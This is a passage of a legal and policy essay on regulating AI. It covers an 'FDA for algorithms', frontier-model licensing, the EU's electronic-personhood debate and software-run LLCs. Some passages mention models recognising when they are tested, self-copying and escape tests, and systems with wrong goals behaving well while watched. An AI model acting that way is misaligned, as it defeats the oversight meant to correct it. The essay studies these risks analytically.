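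As a "soft-touch" regulator, the agency would require disclosure, which could vary in depth, audience and timing. The lightest rule would have a company let outside experts certify its code or training data, while keeping both secret from everyone else. A stricter rule would make the company describe in plain terms how the algorithm works, how well it works and which mistakes it is most likely to make, much as companies disclose risks to investors. The strictest would make it publish technical details, even where state law protected them as trade secrets.

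Only the most complex and dangerous algorithms would need premarket approval. A company would agree on studies with the agency and use them to prove that its product met the standard. Approval could come with conditions. For example, the agency might allow a program to control a car's speed only on motorways, and could then punish a company that sold it for city streets.

### Why one federal agency

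Tutt favors a single federal agency, but he also considers leaving regulation to the states, whose courts adapted tort law to cars. He acknowledges the criticism that federal agencies focus on a narrow mission, react to whatever is in the news and treat similar risks differently. But he thinks expertise and protection from politics would reduce these faults, and that a single agency could more easily attract the few people who understand the technology. Algorithms also cross state lines, and he expects companies to prefer one national standard to fifty state standards.

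Since Tutt wrote, the states have done more to regulate AI than he expected, and Congress has done less. By early 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that require developers of advanced AI to disclose safety information. Tutt had proposed soft-touch regulation of this kind as part of his federal agency's role. The laws are similar enough that large developers can comply with all of them, though this may change if more states pass their own.

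Tutt's case against relying on existing regulators is stronger. If the car regulator and the aviation regulator each examined the same algorithm, they might set different standards for it and never share what they learned. He also drew on Bar-Gill and Warren's argument for a consumer finance agency, which found that banking regulators had the power to protect borrowers but little interest in doing so, while the Federal Trade Commission was interested but lacked the power. Tutt expected the same mismatch among agencies that each had authority over a small share of the algorithms in use.

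General-purpose AI models have made this overlap much more common since 2017, because a doctor, a trader and an engineer may now all use the same model. But the agency would still need to know about medicine, finance and engineering to judge whether the model was safe for each of them. Tutt accepts that other agencies could keep primary responsibility for their own fields and share the work, but he wants the new agency to have final authority over the safety of algorithms.

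Tutt modeled his proposed agency on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Elizabeth Warren had proposed, because it was quick, powerful and insulated from politics. The bureau later lost that insulation. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the bureau's director at will, and in February 2025 an acting director told the staff to stop nearly all their work.

### Drugs and algorithms

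Tutt compares algorithms to drugs because people may not fully understand how either works. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it noticed that the drug caused erections. Rogaine, the hair-growth treatment, began as a medicine for high blood pressure. Chemists may never learn exactly how a drug helps or harms people, but the FDA can still require evidence that it is safe and effective. Tutt thinks a regulator could treat black-box algorithms the same way.

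Tutt also draws on the FDA's history. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze, without testing whether the mixture was safe. More than a hundred people died. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative it was already distributing for supposed experiments. The FDA delayed approval for a year, during which doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules on clinical trials. Tutt wants lawmakers to act on algorithms before a similar disaster.

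This history supports compulsory testing more than special rules for mysterious products. The FDA already knew that diethylene glycol was poisonous, and a simple test would have shown it. Early action also looks unlikely, because Congress twice acted only after a disaster.

A clinical trial can test whether a drug works even if nobody knows how it works. Researchers randomly divide patients with the same illness into two groups, then give one group the drug and the other a placebo or an existing treatment. If 150 of 1,000 patients on the placebo have a heart attack, but only 100 of 1,000 on the drug do, the drug probably works. A trial also measures common side effects but can miss rare ones. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000.

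The results of a drug trial remain useful because the pill stays the same and doctors mostly give it to patients like those in the trial. Tests of a program that looks for lung cancer in X-rays can be almost as useful, because researchers can compare its answers with biopsies and a hospital can keep using the same version for the same purpose.

Unlike a drug, a general-purpose model may change during its trial. If the trial takes six months and the company updates the model every month, the agency will approve a version that is six updates old. Customers will also use the model for tasks that nobody tested, perhaps to draft a will, write software for an insulin pump or ask about chest pain, and good results on one task are weak evidence of how it will do on the others. A bad reaction to a drug usually harms the person who took it, whereas a model that helps someone make a weapon can harm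 people who have never used the model. A pill also works the same way in a trial as at home, but developers including Anthropic have reported that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

No single test could serve as a clinical trial for a general model. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, concludes that FDA methods are best suited to applications, where testers know what the product is for. They could run a trial of a medical chatbot built on a general model, for example. For the underlying model, the institute doubts that anyone could list all the possible harms in advance. It suggests borrowing from how financial regulators treat risks to the whole banking system, and requiring developers at least to document the model and its training data.

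Another substitute is to test the model for a few very dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping to make biological weapons. This resembles a laboratory test for poison more than a clinical trial, because it measures what the model can do rather than how often it does harm in ordinary use. Testers don't need to foresee every use, and they can repeat automated tests after each update. But a reassuring result is weak evidence, because even if fifty experts fail to get dangerous help from a model, another may succeed.

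The AI Now Institute adds that the FDA requires evidence that a drug is both safe and effective, while AI policy has concentrated on harm. Tutt did want proof of effectiveness, but effectiveness is hard to define for a product with no particular purpose. Without that proof, a regulator cannot weigh a model's risks against its benefits.

### Updates, expertise and internal use

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thought the actual FDA was already too rigid for medical algorithms. *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (Price 2017) uses the example of an opaque program that recommends an insulin dose to a diabetic patient. Price agreed that someone has to check such programs, but he expected the FDA's traditional methods to hold back innovation and block algorithms that change as new data arrives. He wanted developers to disclose the information behind their algorithms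 so that hospitals, doctors and insurers could help the FDA evaluate them in use.

Price objects to relying on the agency's approval, not to oversight itself, and his remedy resembles the disclosure rules that Tutt also proposed. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a medical device together with a plan for later changes, so that the maker can update the software within that plan without a new application. This is useful when a company knows what it intends to change, but a developer of general models often discovers what a new version can do only after training it.

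Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* makes a related criticism, that premarket review misses the unpredictable behaviour some medical AI shows only after hospitals start using it. The institute recommends cheap, targeted monitoring after sale. Monitoring would catch many errors in reading X-rays, but it would offer little protection against a failure that was disastrous the first time it happened.

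Another objection is that the government would not know enough to run the agency. In *Administering Artificial Intelligence*, Solow-Niederman (2020) argues that AI's speed, complexity and unpredictability strain the usual tools of administrative law, and that private companies have far more money and expertise than the public bodies meant to oversee them. She concludes that neither an "FDA for algorithms" nor a robotics commission would be very useful as a lasting solution. She proposes that the government focus on the data that goes into AI, so that public values can shape a system before it is finished.

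The small budget and rapid turnover at the federal centre for testing AI support her point about expertise. Her remedy is less convincing, because large companies also hold much of the data, and officials would need nearly as much expertise to judge what a model might learn from it. Premarket approval at least makes the company produce the evidence. The AI Now Institute argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until the FDA gave companies a reason to find out, and that AI companies might respond the same way. It also warns that industry fees help pay for the FDA's reviews, which gives companies some leverage over the agency.

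Daniel Carpenter, whose history of the FDA Tutt relies on, wrote a 2024 paper with Carson Ezell on approval regulation for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They thought a simple copy of the FDA would fit badly because the product is hard to define exactly, some of the harms can't be given reliable probabilities, and responsibility is spread among the many people who build, adapt and use a model. But they thought regulators could learn from experiments with other rules and from better tests.

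*Certified Safe* (2024) is more hopeful and takes most of its design from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies types of aircraft. A company planning to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power would first need permission. It would have to describe the model, its security and how capable it expected the model to become. During training, the company and the regulator would draw up a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The company could release the model only after the model passed every test.

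*Certified Safe* lists several obstacles, and the most awkward for Tutt's proposal is that a company can use a model without selling it. A drug company earns nothing from a drug until patients can buy it. An AI company can use an unreleased model to write its software and do its research, and the model could cause harm there too. An agency that reviews models only before they go on the market would never review this one. The other obstacles are writing a complete list of requirements, finding reliable experiments to test them, choosing a computing threshold that covers the right models, and keeping the cost down.

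### From Altman to Amodei

The idea gained powerful supporters after chatbots became popular. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could withdraw a licence, and a model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as one to see whether it could copy itself and escape. Like Tutt's proposal, this is premarket approval, but it depends on how capable a model is rather than on how an algorithm works and what people use it for. Altman did not name Tutt or any other scholar in that answer, which the AI Now Institute quotes.

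Later in 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one at all. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called licensing and the other proposals of the time a "recipe for technological stagnation". Microsoft lobbied for licences, which added to suspicions that large companies expected the rules to keep out smaller ones. The worry is reasonable, since a company with billions of dollars can afford an approval process that would ruin a start-up. Requiring licences only above a high computing threshold would exempt most small companies, but not a new one that wanted to compete at the frontier.

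Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the idea in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. He compares AI with cars, aircraft and drugs but chooses the FAA as his model. Qualified outsiders would have to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then "block or deter" a model's release. A frontier model would be obsolete long before it finished a process as slow as drug approval. In the same essay, Amodei complains that new drugs typically spend seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he asks for the FDA to move faster.

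In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, although he still opposed a general pause. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, the plan would let the government block an internal training run as well as a release. A qualified agency would stop models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safety and security. Parekh calls this close to "a license to train". The plan would address internal use, which premarket approval leaves open. But a regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it would have to rely on forecasts, tests of earlier models and checks during training.

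Whether Amodei's plan counts as premarket approval depends on what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could generally start selling a new drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days. Since 1962 it has had to wait for the agency's approval. Amodei's plan combines compulsory testing with a power to block, which is closer to the 1938 rule, though Congress could easily require approval instead. In his essays, neither the June discussion of regulation nor the November list of principles mentions Tutt.

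Amodei also wants a legal waiting period before a new frontier model may help to build its successors. This is aimed at self-improvement, which Tutt put at the top of his scale and thought was probably a long way off. Amodei now says AI could be capable of it "in the near future". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. Unlike an approval requirement, the wait can end without anyone having found the model safe.

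Altman seems less interested in a regulator than he was in 2023. Parekh notes that, on the same day Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published one calling for shared limits on the most capable AI but giving the government no part in enforcing them.

In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft bill would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Tutt wanted federal rules to override state rules, and thought companies would also welcome protection from later lawsuits. Amodei instead wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and he says a company that follows the rules should still be liable for the harm it does.

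## The European Parliament's 2017 resolution and legal personhood for machines

Congress did not create Calo's commission or the agencies that Scherer and Tutt wanted. A group of European scholars reached a legislature much sooner, presenting guidelines on robots to the European Parliament in September 2014. In February 2017 the Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose rules on who pays when a robot does harm. It also asked the Commission to study whether the most sophisticated robots should become "electronic persons" that pay for the damage they cause.

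### From RoboLaw to the Parliament

The scholars belonged to RoboLaw, a project of lawyers, philosophers and engineers led by Erica Palmerini of the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. It began in 2012 and cost €1.9 million, of which the Commission paid €1.4 million, according to Robohub's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014). The team published its guidelines on 22 September 2014 and presented them at the Parliament two days later.

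RoboLaw doubted that one law could suit every robot, so it studied driverless cars, surgical robots, artificial limbs and care robots separately. Its *Final Report Summary* concludes that legislators could choose to make robots legal persons. The robots would have to be registered and own property, and somebody would have to represent them in court.

Palmerini and her colleague Andrea Bertolini explained how legal personhood for robots might work in a chapter of Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues (2014), *Upcoming Issues of EU Law*, a collection that the Parliament's legal affairs committee had requested. They suggested personhood only for care robots, which might run errands for an elderly owner. Such a robot would have its own capital, as a company does, and whoever supplied the capital would ultimately bear the cost of any damage. If the robot earned fees, its owner could take part of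 them as a dividend and leave the rest to pay for accidents. The arrangement did not depend on whether the robot had a mind. They added that insurance could achieve some of the same results.

The committee set up a working group on robots in January 2015. Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, was responsible for its report. She told Weng in *A European perspective on robot law* that she was not a scientist. She had studied Latin, Greek and French and worked as a teacher before going into politics.

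The wording of Delvaux (2016), *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*, shows RoboLaw's influence. RoboLaw had written that manufacturers, owners or users could be strictly liable if a robot counted as a dangerous object or fell under product liability law, and Delvaux's draft has nearly the same sentence. The scholars had advised treating each kind of robot separately, but Delvaux wanted a common definition of "smart autonomous robots" and a common set of liability rules, which might cover both a driverless car and a robot that helps people bathe. After the final vote, Bertolini objected in Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* that robots have very little in common and that no single body of rules could fit them all.

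### The draft and the final text

The Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). The Parliament's own online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the vote as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The Commission could refuse the Parliament's requests but had to give reasons.

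Most of Delvaux's proposals survived in a weaker form in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| European robotics agency | Create one | Consider creating one |
| Public register | Advanced robots | Certain categories of advanced robots, where necessary |
| Basis of liability | Strict liability | Either strict liability or liability for whoever is able to reduce the risk, after a study by the Commission |
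| Compulsory insurance | For robots in general | For certain categories, where necessary |
| Compensation fund | Pays uninsured claims and can hold the robot's earnings | Pays uninsured claims |
| Electronic persons | Study a status with "specific rights and obligations" | Study a status "in the long run", with a duty to pay for damage and no mention of rights |

Delvaux had also wanted governments to consider a basic income, and companies to report how many robots they used. The Parliament removed both ideas. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* quotes her complaint on Twitter about a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate".

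Some of the Parliament's cuts to Delvaux's draft were careless. Delvaux had written that a fund would not only pay uninsured claims but also hold investments and payments for the robot's services. The Parliament deleted the second half but kept "not only", so the resolution implies that the fund has another purpose without saying what it is.

The Parliament's changes to the draft's rules on responsibility mattered more. Under the draft, the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsibility the people involved would bear. The Parliament reversed this, making the person who trained a robot more responsible the longer the training and the greater the robot's autonomy. It also added that, for the time being, a human and not a robot must be responsible. This requirement is hard to reconcile with electronic personhood, which may be why the Parliament postponed that idea to "the long run".

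The resolution covers only robots with "at least a minor physical support". Balkin's criticism of Calo also applies to the resolution, because a program that trades shares or gives medical advice from a server would be left out of the register, however much harm it did.

The two texts differ most on very capable AI. Delvaux wrote that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. If people did not prepare, this could threaten humanity's ability to control its own creation and perhaps to ensure "the survival of the species". Her warning was closer to Scherer's worry about losing control of AI than to anything in Calo. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, lists an October 2016 committee amendment that would have kept the warning but moved the danger to "some future point". The adopted text mentions only the possibility that AI will surpass human intellectual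 capacity in the long term. It omits the estimate of a few decades, the warnings about control and survival, and Delvaux's hope of "virtually unbounded prosperity".

The Parliament deleted the draft's explanation of why people might lose control of intelligent machines, but it added two passages on the subject. In one, it insisted that humans keep control of such machines "at all times". In the other, it called for research into possible long-term risks.

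### What an electronic person would do

Suppose the delivery robot from the first section works in Brussels as an electronic person. The robotics firm, the software firm and the courier company each put €50,000 into its fund. Anyone who looks up the robot's registration number can see who contributed and how much the fund will pay. The robot knocks down a pedestrian, whose injuries cost €100,000, then crashes into a shop and starts a fire that does €300,000 of damage.

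Both victims could sue the robot, but someone would have to hire its lawyer and decide whether to settle. The resolution leaves open who that would be. It would probably be the three companies or their insurer, the same parties the victims would have faced anyway.

The fund holds €150,000, and the claims come to €400,000. Under Delvaux's version, the shopkeeper could claim only "within the limits of that fund", so the shop would bear at least half of its €300,000 loss. The pedestrian is in a better position in principle, because under both texts the law may not reduce compensation for injuries just because a machine caused them. If she collects her €100,000 from the fund first, the shopkeeper gets €50,000. If the shopkeeper empties the fund first, someone else would have to pay her. Delvaux exempted injuries from the fund's limits, which suggests that the companies would have to pay, but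 neither text makes this clear. If they do have to pay, she gains nothing from the robot's legal personhood, and if they don't, her right to full compensation is worthless once the fund is empty.

A limit on property claims also gives the companies less reason to be careful, much as being judgment-proof would, even if they have plenty of money. A fire that does €1 million of damage would cost them no more than one that does €150,000.

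Compulsory insurance can protect victims without making robots legal persons, as it could with Vladeck's insured car. In September 2016 ROSE, a Finnish research project on robots, pointed out that the insurance, funds and registration numbers that Delvaux proposed did not depend on electronic personhood. Personhood would also let a robot own property and make contracts in its own name. Bertolini and Palmerini thought it might also help people buy and sell shares in a robot, but a company can already own a robot and sell shares in itself.

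### The case against it

Computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two law professors, Mihailis Diamantis and Tom Grant, set out the best-known academic objections in 2017. In *How do we hold AI itself accountable*, Bryson (2018) gives her co-authors most of the credit. The three accept that legislators could make robots legal persons. Legal personhood is a collection of rights and duties, which legislators can grant in any combination. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person mainly so that nobody could own it.

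Bryson and her co-authors objected that new legal persons can weaken the law's protection of people. Some lack the money to meet their duties, and others have money but no court can hold them to account. One of their examples is the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that bought and sold tin to steady its price. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing huge sums to banks and metal brokers. Its member governments could easily have paid, but the English courts held that they did not have to, because the council was a separate legal person. Bryson and her co-authors feared that companies would use robots in the same way. They also saw no moral duty to run this risk, since people decide what machines to build and need not build any that deserve legal protection.

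One reply to the Tin Council example is that ordinary companies have the same fault. Limited liability protects shareholders from a company's debts, and the law responds by requiring insurance and, in cases of abuse, by making the owners pay. The Parliament wanted insurance and a fund, so it was not proposing robots with no means of paying claims. The reply is fair, but it means that the insurance would protect the victims and legal personhood would add little.

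Some philosophers argue that any being capable of choosing its own ends deserves legal recognition, whatever the consequences for everyone else. The Parliament was considering a different kind of machine and trying to decide who should pay for accidents.

The more public attack came in 2018, in an open letter by Nathalie Nevejans, who taught law at the University of Artois in France. She had already criticised electronic personhood in *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for the European Parliament, and she wrote the letter when she heard that the Commission might take up the idea. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, Nevejans says she modelled it on Elon Musk's open letter. By April more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed. Euronews (2018) quotes their verdict that electronic personhood would be "ideological and nonsensical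 and non-pragmatic". UP' Magazine later counted 220 signatures.

The signatories thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction. They also argued that no existing kind of legal personhood would suit robots. If robots had the status of human beings, they would acquire human rights, which would weaken people's own. If they had the status of companies, human beings would have to represent and direct them.

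The point about human rights addressed something the Parliament had not asked for. Delvaux's draft did mention "specific rights", but the final text omitted them, and companies have long held legal rights without being considered human. The claim about overestimated abilities was stronger in 2018 than it is now that AI agents complete long tasks with little supervision. But better abilities don't justify personhood, because a capable robot can still have an insured owner. Delvaux told Politico that she was not sure legal personhood was a good idea, but that existing law was inadequate and every option deserved consideration.

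### Companies without people

The signatories' argument about companies was the most legally interesting because an American scholar had already challenged its premise. In articles published in 2014 and 2015, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that existing law would allow software to run a company with no humans controlling it.

Bayern used the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible kind of American business whose owners are called members. An LLC's internal rules are mostly whatever its operating agreement provides. His method has four steps:

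1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program, and any machines or money it needs, to the company.
4. The founder resigns, which leaves a company with no members.

Only the company is a legal person, but because it must do what the program decides, the program has most of the practical benefits of personhood. An ordinary corporation would be less suitable because states such as Delaware require corporate directors to be human.

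The last step is difficult because, under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replied that an operating agreement can change this rule, which is not on the model law's list of rules that an agreement may not alter. If a court disagreed, the founder could set up two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Each LLC would still have a member, but no human would own either.

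In 2018 Scherer, who had proposed the certification scheme, argued that Bayern had misread the statutes. Legislators wrote them assuming that every company would ultimately have people behind it, and Scherer expected courts to avoid an interpretation that nobody had intended. An operating agreement is also an agreement of the LLC's members, so it is unclear what remains of it when there are none. Whether the method works also depends on the state. In Delaware, an LLC that loses its last member generally dissolves unless somebody agrees to continue it and a new member joins. No court seems to have ruled on the question.

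The wording of the model law plausibly supports Bayern's reading, but a judge facing an injured person and an ownerless company would have good reason to look beyond the wording. The dispute matters less than it seems, because the law already allows a founder to remain a member and let the program make every decision. Unlike an ownerless company, that business would have a human owner who profits from it, can shut it down, and can be questioned by a court.

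Lynn LoPucki, a law professor then at the University of California, Los Angeles, took Bayern's method seriously and found it alarming. In a 2018 article he called companies controlled by algorithms "algorithmic entities" and predicted that they would do best in crime and terrorism, because fear of prison limits what human criminals will do but does not deter a program. A company also gives the program a legal identity, which lets it trade and accumulate money without revealing that no human is in charge.

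LoPucki also thought governments would find these companies very hard to stop. American states generally do not know who controls the companies they register. If one state banned algorithmic control, a company could move its registration to another. States that earn fees from registering companies also have little reason to be strict. He believed similar methods would work with most kinds of company in most countries.

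Congress later tried to close part of this gap in order to combat money laundering. A 2021 law required most small companies to tell the Treasury which people own or control them. A company with no members and no human manager would have had difficulty complying. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so LoPucki's complaint is largely true again for American LLCs.

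His prediction about crime is less certain. Criminals already hide behind companies with false or paid directors, and a program that can steal money online may not need a company at all. A registered company also has drawbacks for a criminal program, since a bank can freeze the company's account and a court can seize its assets.

A pedestrian injured by a robot would be worse off if one of Bayern's memberless LLCs ran it than if the robot were an electronic person. Under the Parliament's proposal, the robot would at least have had a register entry, a fund and probably insurance. If the robot broke her leg and the LLC had $10,000, she could win a $100,000 judgment against the LLC but collect only $10,000. To recover the rest, she would have to show that the robot was defective or that the founder had been careless in setting up the company.

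### What became law

Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, called the resolution crucial, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, but the Commission never proposed electronic personhood. Its AI strategy of 25 April 2018, published less than two weeks after the press reported the open letter, did not include the idea. The letter can hardly have been the only reason, since the Commission must have written most of the strategy by then. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission concluded that machines did not need legal personality, because the law could always attribute any harm they caused to existing people or companies. The Parliament agreed in a second resolution in October 2020.

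Some of the Parliament's other requests had more success. The EU's AI Act of 2024 provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, and the Commission now has an AI Office with powers over developers that the advisory agency the Parliament proposed would have lacked. The EU has not introduced compulsory insurance for robots in general.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives on liability. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove negligence by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's proven fault had caused the harm. Member states and industry questioned whether it was needed. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement and would withdraw the proposal, which it did that year.

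The other proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. The pedestrian could therefore sue the firm that wrote the robot's program, which was difficult under the American law that Vladeck described. A court must also consider the robot's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it was defective.

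The directive comes close to solving Vladeck's problem of the unexplained crash. The victim still has to prove a defect, but a court can presume one if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if the victim shows that a defect is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The woman on the crossing would have a good chance of recovering her losses from the carmaker or from a supplier whose part was defective, even though nobody could explain why the car failed to stop. If every liable company is insolvent, a member state may pay victims from a compensation scheme, which is a modest version of the fund the Parliament wanted.

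The directive covers injury, damage to property and lost data. It does not help someone who loses a job or a loan because of a faulty program. That person must still rely on discrimination law, data protection law or each country's ordinary negligence rules. The abandoned directive would have made those negligence rules easier to use.

In the United States, some legislators have tried to rule out personhood for AI before anyone seriously proposes it. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, declaring that AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" shall not be granted personhood. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reports that the law's sponsor warned of orangutans with rights and brothels staffed by robots. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. A 2023 North Dakota bill originally denied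 personhood to corporations as well, but legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person". *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, which draws on legislative records and interviews with state representatives, finds that legislators used genetics to decide who can be a person, which explains why some states recognise embryos and reject AI but not why all states recognise companies.

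The same inconsistency leaves room for Bayern's method. In his scheme, the legal person is an LLC, which Idaho and Utah still recognise, and the program is only property whose decisions the company follows. Liebman cites a 2024 article by Linda Halsey, who argued that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the legal status of companies that AI operates. A bill that Ohio state representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025 addresses Bayern's method more directly. It would deny AI personhood and the right to marry, and would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Even this might not stop a founder whose operating agreement requires the company to follow a program's decisions without giving the program any of these positions.

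## What the legal works said about losing control of AI

A company that has no human owner and must obey a program raises, on a small scale, the fear that people could lose control of AI altogether. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, wrote about this fear in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He preferred publicly funding research on safe AI to banning dangerous AI, and suggested a research programme like those that the National Institutes of Health funds in medicine.

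A ban would be hard to enforce. Scherer quotes McGinnis's observation that AI research "is done by institutions no richer than colleges". He also cites Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, who warned in the early 1990s that a country that forbids human-level AI only ensures that somebody else gets it first. A worldwide ban would answer Vinge's objection, but Scherer thought a treaty unlikely until countries had their own AI rules or strongly agreed that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Governments had failed to agree on trade in the Doha talks and on climate in Copenhagen.

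Scherer doubted that McGinnis's research programme would be enough by itself. Companies' investment in AI would dwarf any likely public budget, and publishing a safer design doesn't make anyone use it. The point about budgets is weak, because safety research can be useful without matching everything companies spend on AI. Volvo developed the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers copy it for free. But the point about adoption is good, and seat belts also illustrate it, because the US government eventually had to require them. Scherer suggested combining McGinnis's idea with tort rules that penalise developers who ignore the research.

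### Five words in four texts

The words "existential", "catastrophic", "superintelligence", "Bostrom" and "Yudkowsky" roughly indicate how much these lawyers had read about long-term safety. Scherer's article uses all of them except "Yudkowsky". Vladeck's essay mentions Bostrom in the text and several footnotes, and uses "catastrophic" to describe a plane crash and in the title of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book Bostrom co-edited. Tutt cites Yudkowsky's chapter in the same book and also uses "catastrophic" to describe a car crash. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), Calo discusses Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and existential threats at some length in order to disagree.

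| Work | On catastrophic loss of control | Safety authors cited | Is the proposal designed for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladeck | Uses HAL to introduce a question about compensation | Bostrom | No |
| Scherer | Explains how it could happen, without saying how likely it is | Bostrom, Muehlhauser, Russell, Soares and Fallenstein | Partly |
| Tutt | Mentions self-improving AI as probably distant | Yudkowsky | No, though approval before sale could help |
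| Calo | Rejects it for the foreseeable future | Bostrom and Russell, as people he disagrees with | No |

These findings cover four texts, and other lawyers may have gone further. Delvaux's draft for the European Parliament warned about human survival more bluntly than any of the four, but her colleagues removed the warning.

### Scherer on local and general control

Scherer writes that a machine can get out of control for ordinary reasons, such as corrupted files, damaged sensors, security breaches, or acting faster than people can respond. A deliberate design choice may also have an effect the designers never intended, and he finds this possibility the most interesting. Better manufacturing would not prevent it, because the machine would be working as designed. If the machine can also learn and adapt, people may find it hard to regain control.

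If a courier company's delivery robot stops obeying the company, but an engineer at the robotics firm can still switch it off, the company has lost local control, because the people legally responsible for the robot can't direct it but somebody else can. If nobody can switch it off, there has been a general loss of control. With one battery-powered robot, this would last only until the battery ran out. It would be much more serious with a program that had copied itself onto computers in many countries.

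Scherer points out that even a general loss of control might not endanger the public if the system's goals matched the public's. For example, a robot that ignored every command but kept delivering parcels carefully would be a nuisance, not a danger. Making the goals match is difficult because people can hardly define their own values precisely. On this point Scherer cites three works on long-term safety: *Why We Need Friendly AI* by Luke Muehlhauser and Bostrom, an online essay by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the technical research agenda that Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

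Scherer argues that a goal that seems harmless can still lead to disaster, even though engineers write the machine's program and any rules by which it changes its goals. He uses an example from the leading AI textbook, by Russell and Peter Norvig, in which engineers tell a machine to minimise human suffering. People find ways to suffer even in paradise, so the machine would carry out its instructions perfectly by killing everyone as soon as possible.

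Realising that its engineers meant something else might not stop a machine from killing everyone. Scherer quotes Bostrom's point that an AI could "know exactly what we meant and yet be indifferent". Similarly, a tax lawyer can know what Congress intended a deduction to cover and still claim it for a client's yacht.

Many of the people Scherer cites also feared that an AI might improve its own hardware and programming until it was far more capable than its makers, who could then no longer correct a badly chosen goal. If such systems were more than a theoretical possibility, he writes, laws would be needed in advance to keep them under human control, aligned with the public interest, or both. He doesn't estimate how likely they are, and he cites sceptics as well. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote a book on teaching robots right from wrong, thought robots would not try to take over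 the world any time soon but were already causing harm.

Scherer thinks readers who dismiss the risk of catastrophe should still care about control. Programs were already trading shares in nanoseconds, too fast for anyone to step in. A stock exchange can in theory cancel a bad trade, but as AI spreads to other industries, more of its mistakes will be impossible to undo.

### Certifying a system's goals

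Scherer's reading about safety influenced his proposal, which suggests goal alignment as one of the standards for certification. The agency he proposed would have to check whether software had the right goals as well as whether it worked.

Nobody knew how to do that in 2016. The MIRI agenda that Scherer cites is mostly a list of unsolved problems, including how to specify a goal and how to build a system that lets people correct it. His agency would have had to test systems without knowing the solutions to these problems. Good behaviour in tests would not have shown that a system had the right goals, because one with the wrong goals might also behave well while people were watching.

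His closed test environments are better suited to the danger because they would limit the damage a system could do before anyone understood it. But his exemption from strict liability covers these tests, so the victims of a system that escaped during one would presumably have to prove negligence. Since a company may first lose control of a new system while testing it, the exemption weakens the incentive to be careful at the stage when care is most important.

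The scheme's main weakness against a catastrophe is that certification is voluntary, and a company that refuses it can't lose more than it owns. After a general loss of control, there might be no working court to award damages.

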